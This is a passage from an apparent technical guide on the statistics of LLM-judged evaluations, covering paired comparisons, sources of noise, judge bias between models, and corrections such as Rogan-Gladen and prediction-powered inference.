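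A pairwise verdict already compares two answers to the same prompt. But benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 compare each model with a fixed reference model, so to compare two models with each other, the evaluator still has to subtract their scores on each prompt.

Wang calculated how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems. "Averaged" means each model answers every problem many times.

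| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate samples, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

### Prediction noise and data noise

The last row of that table is much better because pairing and averaging reduce different kinds of noise. Wang calls variation in a model's answers to the same question prediction noise. Data noise is variation from the choice of questions, which earlier sections called prompt-sampling noise. Pairing reduces data noise because similar models succeed on similar questions. It doesn't reduce prediction noise, because the random variation in each model's answers is independent of the other's.

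To measure prediction noise and data noise, Wang used results for individual questions to compare all pairs of models on many benchmarks, over 100,000 pairs in total. After pairing, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 sampled answers per model for each problem, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise.

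Averaging out noise can determine whether a result is significant. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

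Whether data noise or prediction noise is larger depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, although the total was about the same. Wang found that the paired variance of the difference in accuracy between two models is usually close to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy of either model and n is the number of questions, so this formula can be used for a quick estimate.

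Separating the two kinds requires at least two answers per question. With K answers, the variance of the questions' average scores still contains some prediction noise, which the evaluator must subtract:

data variance = variance of question averages − (average variance within a question) / K

This correction matters when K is small. In Wang's test with five answers per question, leaving it out made the estimate of data noise wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

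Wang's measurements all come from benchmarks that score correctness, so the finding that prediction noise usually dominates may not hold for benchmarks graded by an LLM judge. A judge adds verdict noise to the prediction noise. Averaging scores over repeated runs, with a new answer generated and graded each time, reduces both.

### What one answer per prompt hides

Two models can both have an expected score of 80% even if one always passes the same 80% of prompts and the other has an 80% chance of passing each prompt. With one answer per prompt, their scores also have the same standard error. If both models answer every prompt again, the first model's results don't change, while the second's change on 32% of prompts.

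Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models. They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and collected six answers to each from every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against references.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored almost the same on a single try, at 97.8% and 97.3%. With four tries per prompt, Astra was right at least once on 97.9% of prompts and every time on 97.5%. Sol was right at least once on 98.4% and every time on 95.8%. Astra's few failures were mostly on prompts it nearly always got wrong, while more of Sol's were on prompts it sometimes got right.

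Small differences between models grow when a model must succeed every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when all 16 tries at a group of four prompts had to succeed. Much of that growth is arithmetic, because one failure in 16 fails the whole group. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts it sometimes got right. A single answer can't distinguish these two kinds of prompt, but more answers would help measure the inconsistent half.

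Judge errors probably explain little of this. Kelly and colleagues had another model audit the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct, though the audit did not cover answers marked correct. The prompts are also unusual, since the researchers kept only those that had caused at least one failure in earlier models.

The inconsistency can be greater for agents, which carry out long tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times. Of 32 test cases, 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Whether the agent's final result passed formal verification accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, far more than any judged component. *AgentLens* chose this model because it was unsteady enough to expose the problem, so this share may not be typical.

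### What mixed models add

The right error bar depends on which claim the evaluator is making. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of the same kind, so its confidence interval must also include prompt-sampling noise.

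On the office-document benchmark from Shaik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 59.35%, plus or minus 1.11 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.83%, plus or minus 0.61. The intervals don't overlap, which supports a lead for GPT-5.5 Thinking on the benchmark's 120 questions. But they measure only how scores vary when the same questions are asked again, so they don't show whether it would also lead on another 120.

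NIST's researchers propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version has one term for each model's ability and one for each question's difficulty:

log[P(correct) / P(incorrect)] = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The method treats the questions' easiness values as random draws from a common distribution, so results from all the models help estimate each one. In tests with 22 models on three benchmarks, it gave similar accuracies to plain averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. It requires more assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution, but an evaluator can check some of them against the data.

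A mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes a set of models that averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. The models were more consistent on each question about small tables than on each question about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more between the table questions. Repeated answers would therefore help more on the fallacies, and new questions would help more on the tables.

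These benchmarks have fixed correct answers. For a judged comparison, an evaluator could add a term for the judge, but would need verdicts from several judges to estimate it.

### Prompts, answers or verdicts

With n prompts, m answers per prompt and k verdicts per answer, the random part of the variance is:

prompt variance / n + answer variance / nm + judge variance / nmk

More prompts reduce all three terms, more answers per prompt reduce the last two, and more verdicts per answer reduce only the last. If a prompt, an answer and a verdict each cost the same, the evaluator should add new prompts first, then new answers with one verdict each, and re-grade old answers last.

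*CyclicJudge* reports that for Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the variance was 1.53 between prompts, 0.27 between answers and 1.49 in a remainder that includes judge noise. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the variance of the model's mean score. Doubling the answers per prompt would cut it by at most 27%, and doubling the verdicts per answer by at most 23%. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between answers was zero, so judging a new answer to the same prompt would help no more than judging the same answer again.

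Getting a second verdict on each prompt can be a better use of a fixed budget than adding prompts if new prompts are expensive, as they may be when an expert has to write them. Let c be the cost of a new prompt and its answers divided by the cost of one verdict, and let r be the judge's variance divided by all the other variance. Two verdicts per prompt are better than one only if c × r is greater than 2. At a win rate near 50%, a new prompt and its answers would have to cost more than 18 times as much as a verdict if the flip rate is 5%, and more than 1.7 times as much if it is 27%.

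*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends estimating the variances in a small pilot and using them to predict the error of each possible design. With the same number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design chosen this way. That comparison did not involve a judge, but the same arithmetic applies to evaluations that do.

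In a safety test with 141 answers, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of the instruction would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every call eight times would raise the cost to 120 times the original but cut the error by only a further 5%. Most of the variance came from differences between judges, which repeating one judge can't remove.

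### Sending extra verdicts to unstable items

Items whose scores vary more need more verdicts. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, developed a method that first grades every item the same number of times to estimate the variance of its scores. It then gives each new call to the item with the largest ratio of estimated variance to calls already made. An item with twice the variance of another ends up with about twice as many calls.

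Saha and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot replies. Two small judges had each rated every answer 30 times, and the test drew from these stored ratings. With 50,000 calls, the method reduced the largest error on any item by 16% to 36% compared with equal allocation, depending on the judge and the quality it was rating. They conclude that the method needs about half as many calls for the same accuracy. This is roughly right, since the method with 50,000 calls beat equal allocation with 100,000 in four of eight cases and fell somewhat short in the others.

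The savings don't carry over directly to comparing two models. The method minimises the worst error on any single item, whereas a win rate depends on the average across items. It also used about 20 calls per item before it began to adapt, far more than most evaluations have the budget for.

When the goal is to estimate an average, the best number of extra calls for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of its verdicts, but allocating calls this way can reduce the standard error only modestly. Suppose the judge with a 27% flip rate splits 50/50 on 270 of the 500 prompts and never changes its verdict on the rest. Three verdicts on every prompt give a standard error of 1.79 points. If the evaluator somehow knew the unstable prompts in advance, gave the others one verdict each and used the remaining calls on the unstable ones, the standard error would be 1.70 points. Collecting one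 verdict on each of 1,500 different prompts would take the same number of calls and give a standard error of 1.29 points.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices. For each item, the method estimates every judge's variance and chooses the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. If the goal is to minimise the total squared error, it gives each item a share of the budget proportional to the square root of that product. The method beat equal allocation on simulated data and on HelpSteer2 ratings from three judges.

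However, it assumes that all the judges give the correct score on average. A judge that repeats the same wrong score has almost no variance, so the method would favour judges like Qwen 3 8B, the repeatable but inaccurate judge described earlier. On HelpSteer2, the error stopped falling before it reached zero. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because the judges' average scores differed from the target.

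### Deciding whether one run is enough

Before comparing two models, an evaluator should work out the smallest difference the comparison could detect. An observed lead is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But if the true lead is exactly that size, about half of runs will not produce a significant result. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors. With 500 prompts, that is 6.3 points, or a true win rate of 56.3%.

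| True win rate | Prompts needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 800 |
| 53% | about 2,200 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

The win rates in this table are the ones the judge would give on average, after noise has shrunk the lead.

A model needs a larger lead if the claim that it is better should also hold for other judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates the smallest significant difference between two models when one judge compares each with the same reference model. It was 10.1 points with 500 prompts and 9.8 with 805. The extra prompts hardly helped because judges disagree about particular models. By Anand's formula, the smallest significant difference would still be about 9 points with unlimited prompts.

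Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers, and 37 were below this limit. The exact share is uncertain because the limit was estimated from only 11 models, four judges and about 20 prompts, and it may differ for other evaluations. Still, the median improvement was only 7 points.

A team can decide whether one run is enough as follows:

1. Choose the smallest win rate that would change the decision, and decide whether the claim covers only these prompts or others like them.
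2. Run a pilot on about 100 prompts. Collect two answers per prompt from each model to make two separate pairs, and have the judge grade each pair twice. Half the disagreement rate on identical pairs is the judge's variance. Half the rate between different pairs for the same prompt is the judge's variance plus the answers' variance. Subtracting that sum from p(1 − p) leaves the variance between prompts.
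3. Check that the repeated verdicts are new. In Anand's study, a service that stored earlier replies initially returned 99.8% of repeats as exact copies, which made judge noise look like zero.
4. Put the three variances into the formula for the planned design, take the square root and multiply by 2.8. If the result is no larger than the lead that matters, one run is enough to deal with random noise, though not with a judge that favours one model.
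5. If the result is too large, add prompts first, then answers, then verdicts, allowing for their costs. Fix the final numbers before looking at the results, because stopping as soon as a lead looks significant produces too many false winners.

Suppose a team has 500 prompts and would switch models for a true win rate of 53%. With one run, the smallest win rate it can reliably detect is 56.3%. Unlimited re-grading of the same prompts would lower that to 55.9% for a judge with a 5% flip rate, or 54.2% for a judge with a 27% flip rate, if the average verdict on each prompt stays the same. Both are still above 53%, so the team needs more prompts or must accept that it can't reliably detect a difference that small.

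## Detecting and correcting a judge that favours one model

Extra prompts and repeated verdicts reduce random noise, but they can't help when a judge makes different mistakes on different models. To find and correct that kind of error, an evaluator needs correct labels, usually from people, for some of the answers.

### From true accuracy to the judge's score

Suppose each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the judge passes or fails it. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Youden's J combines them:

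J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J also equals the judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0 and its verdicts carry no information.

If a model's true accuracy is θ, its score includes the correct answers that the judge passes and the incorrect answers that it passes by mistake:

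expected score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives:

expected score = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6. If model A's true accuracy is 70% and model B's is 75%, the judge passes 63% + 9% = 72% of A's answers and 67.5% + 7.5% = 75% of B's. B's score is right only because the two kinds of error cancel at a true accuracy of 75%. This judge scores less accurate models too high and more accurate models too low, so a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87%.

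B's measured lead shrinks from 5 points to 3, which is J times the true lead. Detecting the smaller lead takes roughly 1/J², or 2.8, times as many prompts if each model answers a separate set. The increase is larger if both models answer the same prompts, because the comparison cancels out shared difficulty but not independent judge errors. For example, if A alone is right on 10% of prompts and B alone on 15%, it takes about 3.8 times as many prompts.

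The same formulas work for pairwise verdicts without ties if "correct" means that people prefer this model's answer and "accuracy" means the win rate people would have given it.

### When the lead vanishes or reverses

So far the judge has had the same error rates for both models. Now suppose the only change is that it passes more of A's incorrect answers, perhaps because A argues for them more persuasively.

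| Share of A's incorrect answers passed | A's score | B's score | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 75% | 3 points |
| 40% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 78% | 75% | −3 points |

Incorrect answers make up 30% of A's total, so each extra 10 points of mistaken passes adds 3 points to A's score. The general rule is:

B's apparent lead = J × B's true lead − advantage given to A

The J in this formula is the judge's J on B's answers. The advantage is the sum of two terms. The first is the judge's sensitivity on A minus its sensitivity on B, multiplied by A's share of correct answers. The second is its rate of mistaken passes on A minus its rate on B, multiplied by A's share of incorrect answers. Li (2026) gives an equivalent formula in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* and notes that close comparisons are the most vulnerable. When the true lead is small, even a small advantage can outweigh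 it.

A larger test set makes this problem worse in practice. For the last row of the table, a test with 500 answers per model would give a 95% confidence interval for B's lead of about −8 to +2 points, which is inconclusive. With 10,000 answers per model, the interval would be about −4.2 to −1.8 points, which looks like strong evidence for the wrong model.

### Evidence that judges treat models differently

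The most familiar worry is that a judge prefers its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this on medical questions by comparing the rank a judge gave its own answer with the ranks other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names made little difference to the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names.

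A judge may rate its own family's answers highly because it favours them or because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that raw score differences can mix the two. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings of the same answers as a baseline to separate them, and found no significant family preference for any of three model families. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations, against the judge's own family. These results suggest that self-preference depends on the judge and the task, so an evaluator has to measure it.

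Li found a larger effect that has little to do with model family. In the study, 35 versions of a coding agent each attempted the same 250 software issues, and the projects' own tests determined whether each fix worked. Three judges read the fixes without seeing the test results. They passed many fixes that had failed the tests, and how often they did so varied widely between agents. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three, the rate ranged from 2% to 69%, with a median of 40%.

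The judges passed more failed fixes from the more capable agents, even on the same issue. The rank correlation between an agent's true success rate and the judge's tendency to pass its failed fixes averaged 0.82 across the judges. Stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Some of the failed fixes may also have been sound solutions that the tests wrongly rejected, but independent human reviewers have not yet finished checking them.

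This pattern favours the better model, so it exaggerates leads, whereas the bias in the worked example reversed one. If the judge passed 40% of B's incorrect answers and 30% of A's, B would score 77.5% and appear to lead by 5.5 points. This is close to the true lead of 5 points only because two errors offset each other.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, solving the earlier formula for θ recovers the true accuracy:

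corrected accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / J

For A, this is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 70%, and for B it is 75%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, in which people have labelled the same answers as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the correction to LLM judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Let p be the judge's score on n test answers, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. The variance of the corrected accuracy θ is approximately:

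[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of θ. Lee and colleagues make it more accurate for small samples by adding one pass and one fail to each calibration group and about two of each to the test results, and by shifting the centre slightly. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

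Dividing by J² increases the variance more for weak judges. A judge with a J of 0.3 gives four times the variance of one with a J of 0.6, even before allowing for its higher error rates.

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and measured how often the estimated win rates put six models in the right order. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the correction raised this rate from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the rate from 86% to 46%. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the rate from 61% to 75%. A correction based on too few labels can therefore add more error from noise than it removes by reducing bias.

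### How many human labels the correction needs

If the judge from the worked example gives a model a score of 0.7, the corrected accuracy is (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.6, or about 67%. To get a 95% interval 10 points wide, the evaluator needs about 540 labels, half for correct answers and half for incorrect ones.

That figure assumes an unlimited number of test answers. With 5,000 answers, the evaluator needs about 660 labels. With 500, uncertainty from the test set alone would make the interval at least 13 points wide, however many labels the evaluator collected.

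Lee and colleagues' own example requires about 200 labels for the same judge and interval width, but it uses a judge score of 0.3. That score corrects to an accuracy of zero, since this judge would pass 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong. The interval can't extend below zero, so it loses nearly half its width. Few real evaluations have a corrected accuracy of zero, and even for this one their published formula gives about 360 labels when the two groups are equal. The 200 figure is therefore a poor basis for planning a normal evaluation.

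Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels by choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to include:

1. Label a small pilot set, such as 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers, and estimate the judge's error rate on each group.
2. Divide the error rate on incorrect answers by the error rate on correct ones. In the worked example this ratio is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.
3. Set m₀/m₁ to (1/p − 1) times the square root of the ratio.

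For a judge score of 0.7, this gives about 0.74 incorrect answers for each correct one, and the total falls only from 540 to 530. At a judge score of 0.5, the total falls further, from about 880 to 745. Nobody knows whether an answer is correct until a person has labelled it, so the method suits a team that already has a pool of labelled answers and only needs to run the judge on them.

### Prediction-powered inference

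The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's answers, they also provide a direct estimate of its accuracy, which the correction ignores. Prediction-powered inference starts from that direct estimate and uses the judge to improve it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and others apply to LLM judges:

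estimate = human average on labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

Suppose people pass 68% of a labelled sample, while the judge passes 70% of the same sample and 72% of a much larger unlabelled set. The 2-point gap between the judge's pass rates suggests that the labelled sample was slightly harder than usual. With λ at 0.63, the estimate rises to 68 + 0.63 × 2, or about 69.3%.

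The weight λ controls how much the judge's scores matter. At 0 the estimate uses human labels only, and at 1 it is the original form of the method, known as PPI. With a very large unlabelled set, the best value for correct/incorrect verdicts is:

λ = J × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

A poor judge has a J near 0, so λ also falls close to 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels. By contrast, the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error.

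*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as PPI. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case above, with a judge score of 0.7, an interval 10 points wide and unlimited test answers.

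| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, equal groups | about 540 |
| Human labels alone | about 340 |
| PPI++ | about 210 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs more labels here than ignoring the judge altogether, which bears on when human labelling is worth its cost.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes for three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. Each pair had fewer than 50 labels, so even the PPI++ intervals are too wide for most decisions. The uncorrected scores were worse, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, their intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

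PPI++ requires the labelled answers to be representative of the unlabelled ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this as one of the method's core assumptions, along with the independence of the predictor (here, the judge) from the data used for the estimate. A team that adjusts its judge's prompt until the judge agrees with a set of labels therefore needs a new set of labels for the correction.

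### Reusing one model's labels for another

Estimating a judge's error rates once and reusing them avoids the expense of labelling answers from every new model. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this because it remains valid when the test and calibration sets have different accuracies, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When they varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75% in a simulation and kept the test set's at 50%, the Rogan-Gladen estimates stayed accurate but the PPI estimates did not.

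In the worked example, suppose the evaluator has labels for A and wants to estimate B's accuracy from the judge's scores. PPI++ starts from A's 70% and adds the 3-point difference in scores multiplied by a weight, λ, of about 0.63. This gives 72%, but B's true accuracy is 75%. To reach 75%, λ would have to be 1/J, or 1.67. Fiedler shows that with this weight PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction. Any method that reuses labels across models has to multiply the difference in scores by 1/J.

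Fiedler objects that this correction also multiplies any advantage the judge gives one model. In the earlier example, the judge passes 50% of A's incorrect answers and 30% of B's. Suppose the evaluator has labels only for B and so uses B's error rates to correct both scores. B's corrected accuracy is 75%, which is right. A's is (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 80%, but its true accuracy is 70%. The correction has widened A's false lead from 3 points to 5.

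Fiedler agrees with Lee and colleagues on the algebra, but they differ on whether a judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct or also on which model wrote it. Lee and colleagues assume that they depend only on correctness, because evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both sets. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if length, style or prompt type affects the judge, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. Fiedler argues that evaluators should measure the error rates for each model before reusing anything.

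The evidence supports Fiedler when different models are compared. Even with the same instructions, a judge's error rates can differ between models, because models make different kinds of mistakes. Li tested reusing error rates on 20 pairs of coding agents, most of them successive versions of the same product, which should favour reuse. The uncorrected scores misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Lee and colleagues' argument is more plausible when the same model answers a new batch of similar prompts and only its success rate has changed.

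In Fiedler's simulations, two models' true accuracies differed by 5 points, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. The first set kept the judge's J 0.05 apart on the two models and varied its overall level. Intervals from the reused Rogan-Gladen correction missed the true difference in accuracy too often even at moderate values of J, and missed it more often as J fell. The second set fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the reused correction was more biased than the uncorrected scores. Intervals from PPI++ with labels for each model stayed close to their intended 95% coverage in both sets.

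### Mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro

Fiedler then compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key, and the calibration set was a random third of the questions.

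The table shows J for each combination, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
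| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

The next table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The error rates in the reused correction came from Qwen's labels.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
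| Rogan-Gladen, reused labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for both models | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for both models | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the uncorrected scores put it well behind, and the correction with reused labels put it 33 points behind. Neither interval came close to including its true lead. The results were similar with Gemma 4 as the judge, which put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points uncorrected and 21.8 with reused labels. Gemma 4 is from the same family as Gemma 3, so family preference again doesn't explain the bias.

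The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4, the other judge, also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's, which suggests that the rejections depended more on the answers than on either judge. Gemma 3 may often have chosen the right option with little explanation. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was sufficient, while the answer key recorded only the final choice, so rejecting a right answer for thin reasoning would count as a judge error. Judges that can see the final answer may have a higher J.

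Mathematics is more worrying because the warning signs were weak. The intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges, so an evaluator could have concluded that reusing the correction was safe. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the reused correction gave Qwen a clear lead. With Mistral Large, the correction put Gemma 3's accuracy 7.3 points too low, and by Fiedler's formula, 5.4 of those points came from the difference in error rates.

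PPI++ was the best method overall, but it overestimated the lead in biology, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler used one random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative calibration set may partly explain this.

A judge can report a plausible lead even when the scores behind it are inaccurate. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Mistral Large gave Gemma 3 a 2.5-point lead, almost exactly the true 2.6 points, but it scored the models at 72% and 70% when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Its J was below 0.2 for both models, which on its own would have shrunk the lead to less than half a point. The judge's error rates also differed slightly between the two models, and this happened to bring the lead back to nearly its true size.

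### Checking whether a judge treats two models alike

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. An evaluator should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because a judge can have the same J for two models and still favour one. If the judge in the worked example had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 on A's answers, its J would be 0.6 for both models, but A would score 77% and B 75%, which is the wrong order.

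Finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that the judge treats both models alike, because these checks need many labels to detect a difference. In the worked example, B's lead disappears when the judge passes 40% of A's incorrect answers instead of 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the evaluator would need about 350 incorrect answers from each model. Because most answers are correct, finding that many incorrect ones would mean labelling about 2,600 answers in total. Detecting a difference between 30% and 50% would mean labelling about 660.

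Measuring the difference between the models directly is usually more efficient. The evaluator picks a random sample of prompts, has people label both models' answers, and applies PPI++ to the difference on each prompt. This removes any constant advantage the judge gives one model, even if the cause is unknown.

Li simulated this procedure with expert labels for web-browsing agents. With a sample of 80 tasks, the 95% intervals included the true difference 94% of the time, compared with 77% for intervals based only on the judge. But adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels narrowed the intervals by only 13% for the web agents and 5% for the coding agents.

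In the worked example, only A is right on 10% of prompts and only B is right on 15%. Without a judge, people would need to label both answers on about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting B's 5-point lead. With a judge that also grades a very large number of other prompts, they would need to label about 570.

### Using bounds on the error rates

An evaluator who is confident that a judge's error rates lie within certain limits can calculate a range for the true accuracy without any labels. If the judge's score is 72%, its sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and its specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 62% to 78%. This range is far too wide to separate A from B, and adding more test answers won't narrow it.

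*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds on the judge's error rates with a small number of human labels, using a method called constrained maximum likelihood estimation. The method finds the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that make all the human and judge labels most probable. Restricting the error rates to the bounds prevents a small, unrepresentative calibration set from producing an implausible estimate.

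The bounds can come from outside information, but in the paper's experiments they come from the human labels, so the method still needs those labels when the bounds are set this way. The experiments use a 75% credible interval for each error rate, which is a range with a 75% probability of containing that rate, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. The bounds are loose when there are few labels and tighten as more are added.

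The gains are useful but small. Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. It reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is similar to the gain from having roughly 10% more labels. When labels were scarce, grouping the answers by the judge's stated confidence and using separate bounds for each group reduced the error by up to 30%.

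If fixed bounds on the judge's error rates exclude the true rates, the resulting estimate has a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, most of this bias comes from misestimating how often the judge flags good answers, since nearly all the answers are good. Like reused corrections, bounds taken from one model's labels can also be wrong for another model, because the judge's error rates can differ between models.

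## Reading a leaderboard scored by a judge

A leaderboard contains many comparisons, and the ones readers care about most, such as first against second place, often have the smallest leads. To see how an unstable judge affects the rankings, Ayyagari re-ran whole leaderboards and checked which places changed.

Four judges graded ten models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Each judge graded the same stored answers ten times at temperature zero. With ten models, Arena-Hard's 500 prompts gave 5,000 comparisons per run, and AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts gave 8,050. Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's AlpacaEval 2 run early to limit the cost.

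### How often single verdicts changed

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Leader changed, MT-Bench | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% | 7.64 |

The MT-Bench "leader changed" column shows how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher on a question, or whether they tied. It covers only first-turn questions, because the judges saw second-turn questions without the earlier conversation.

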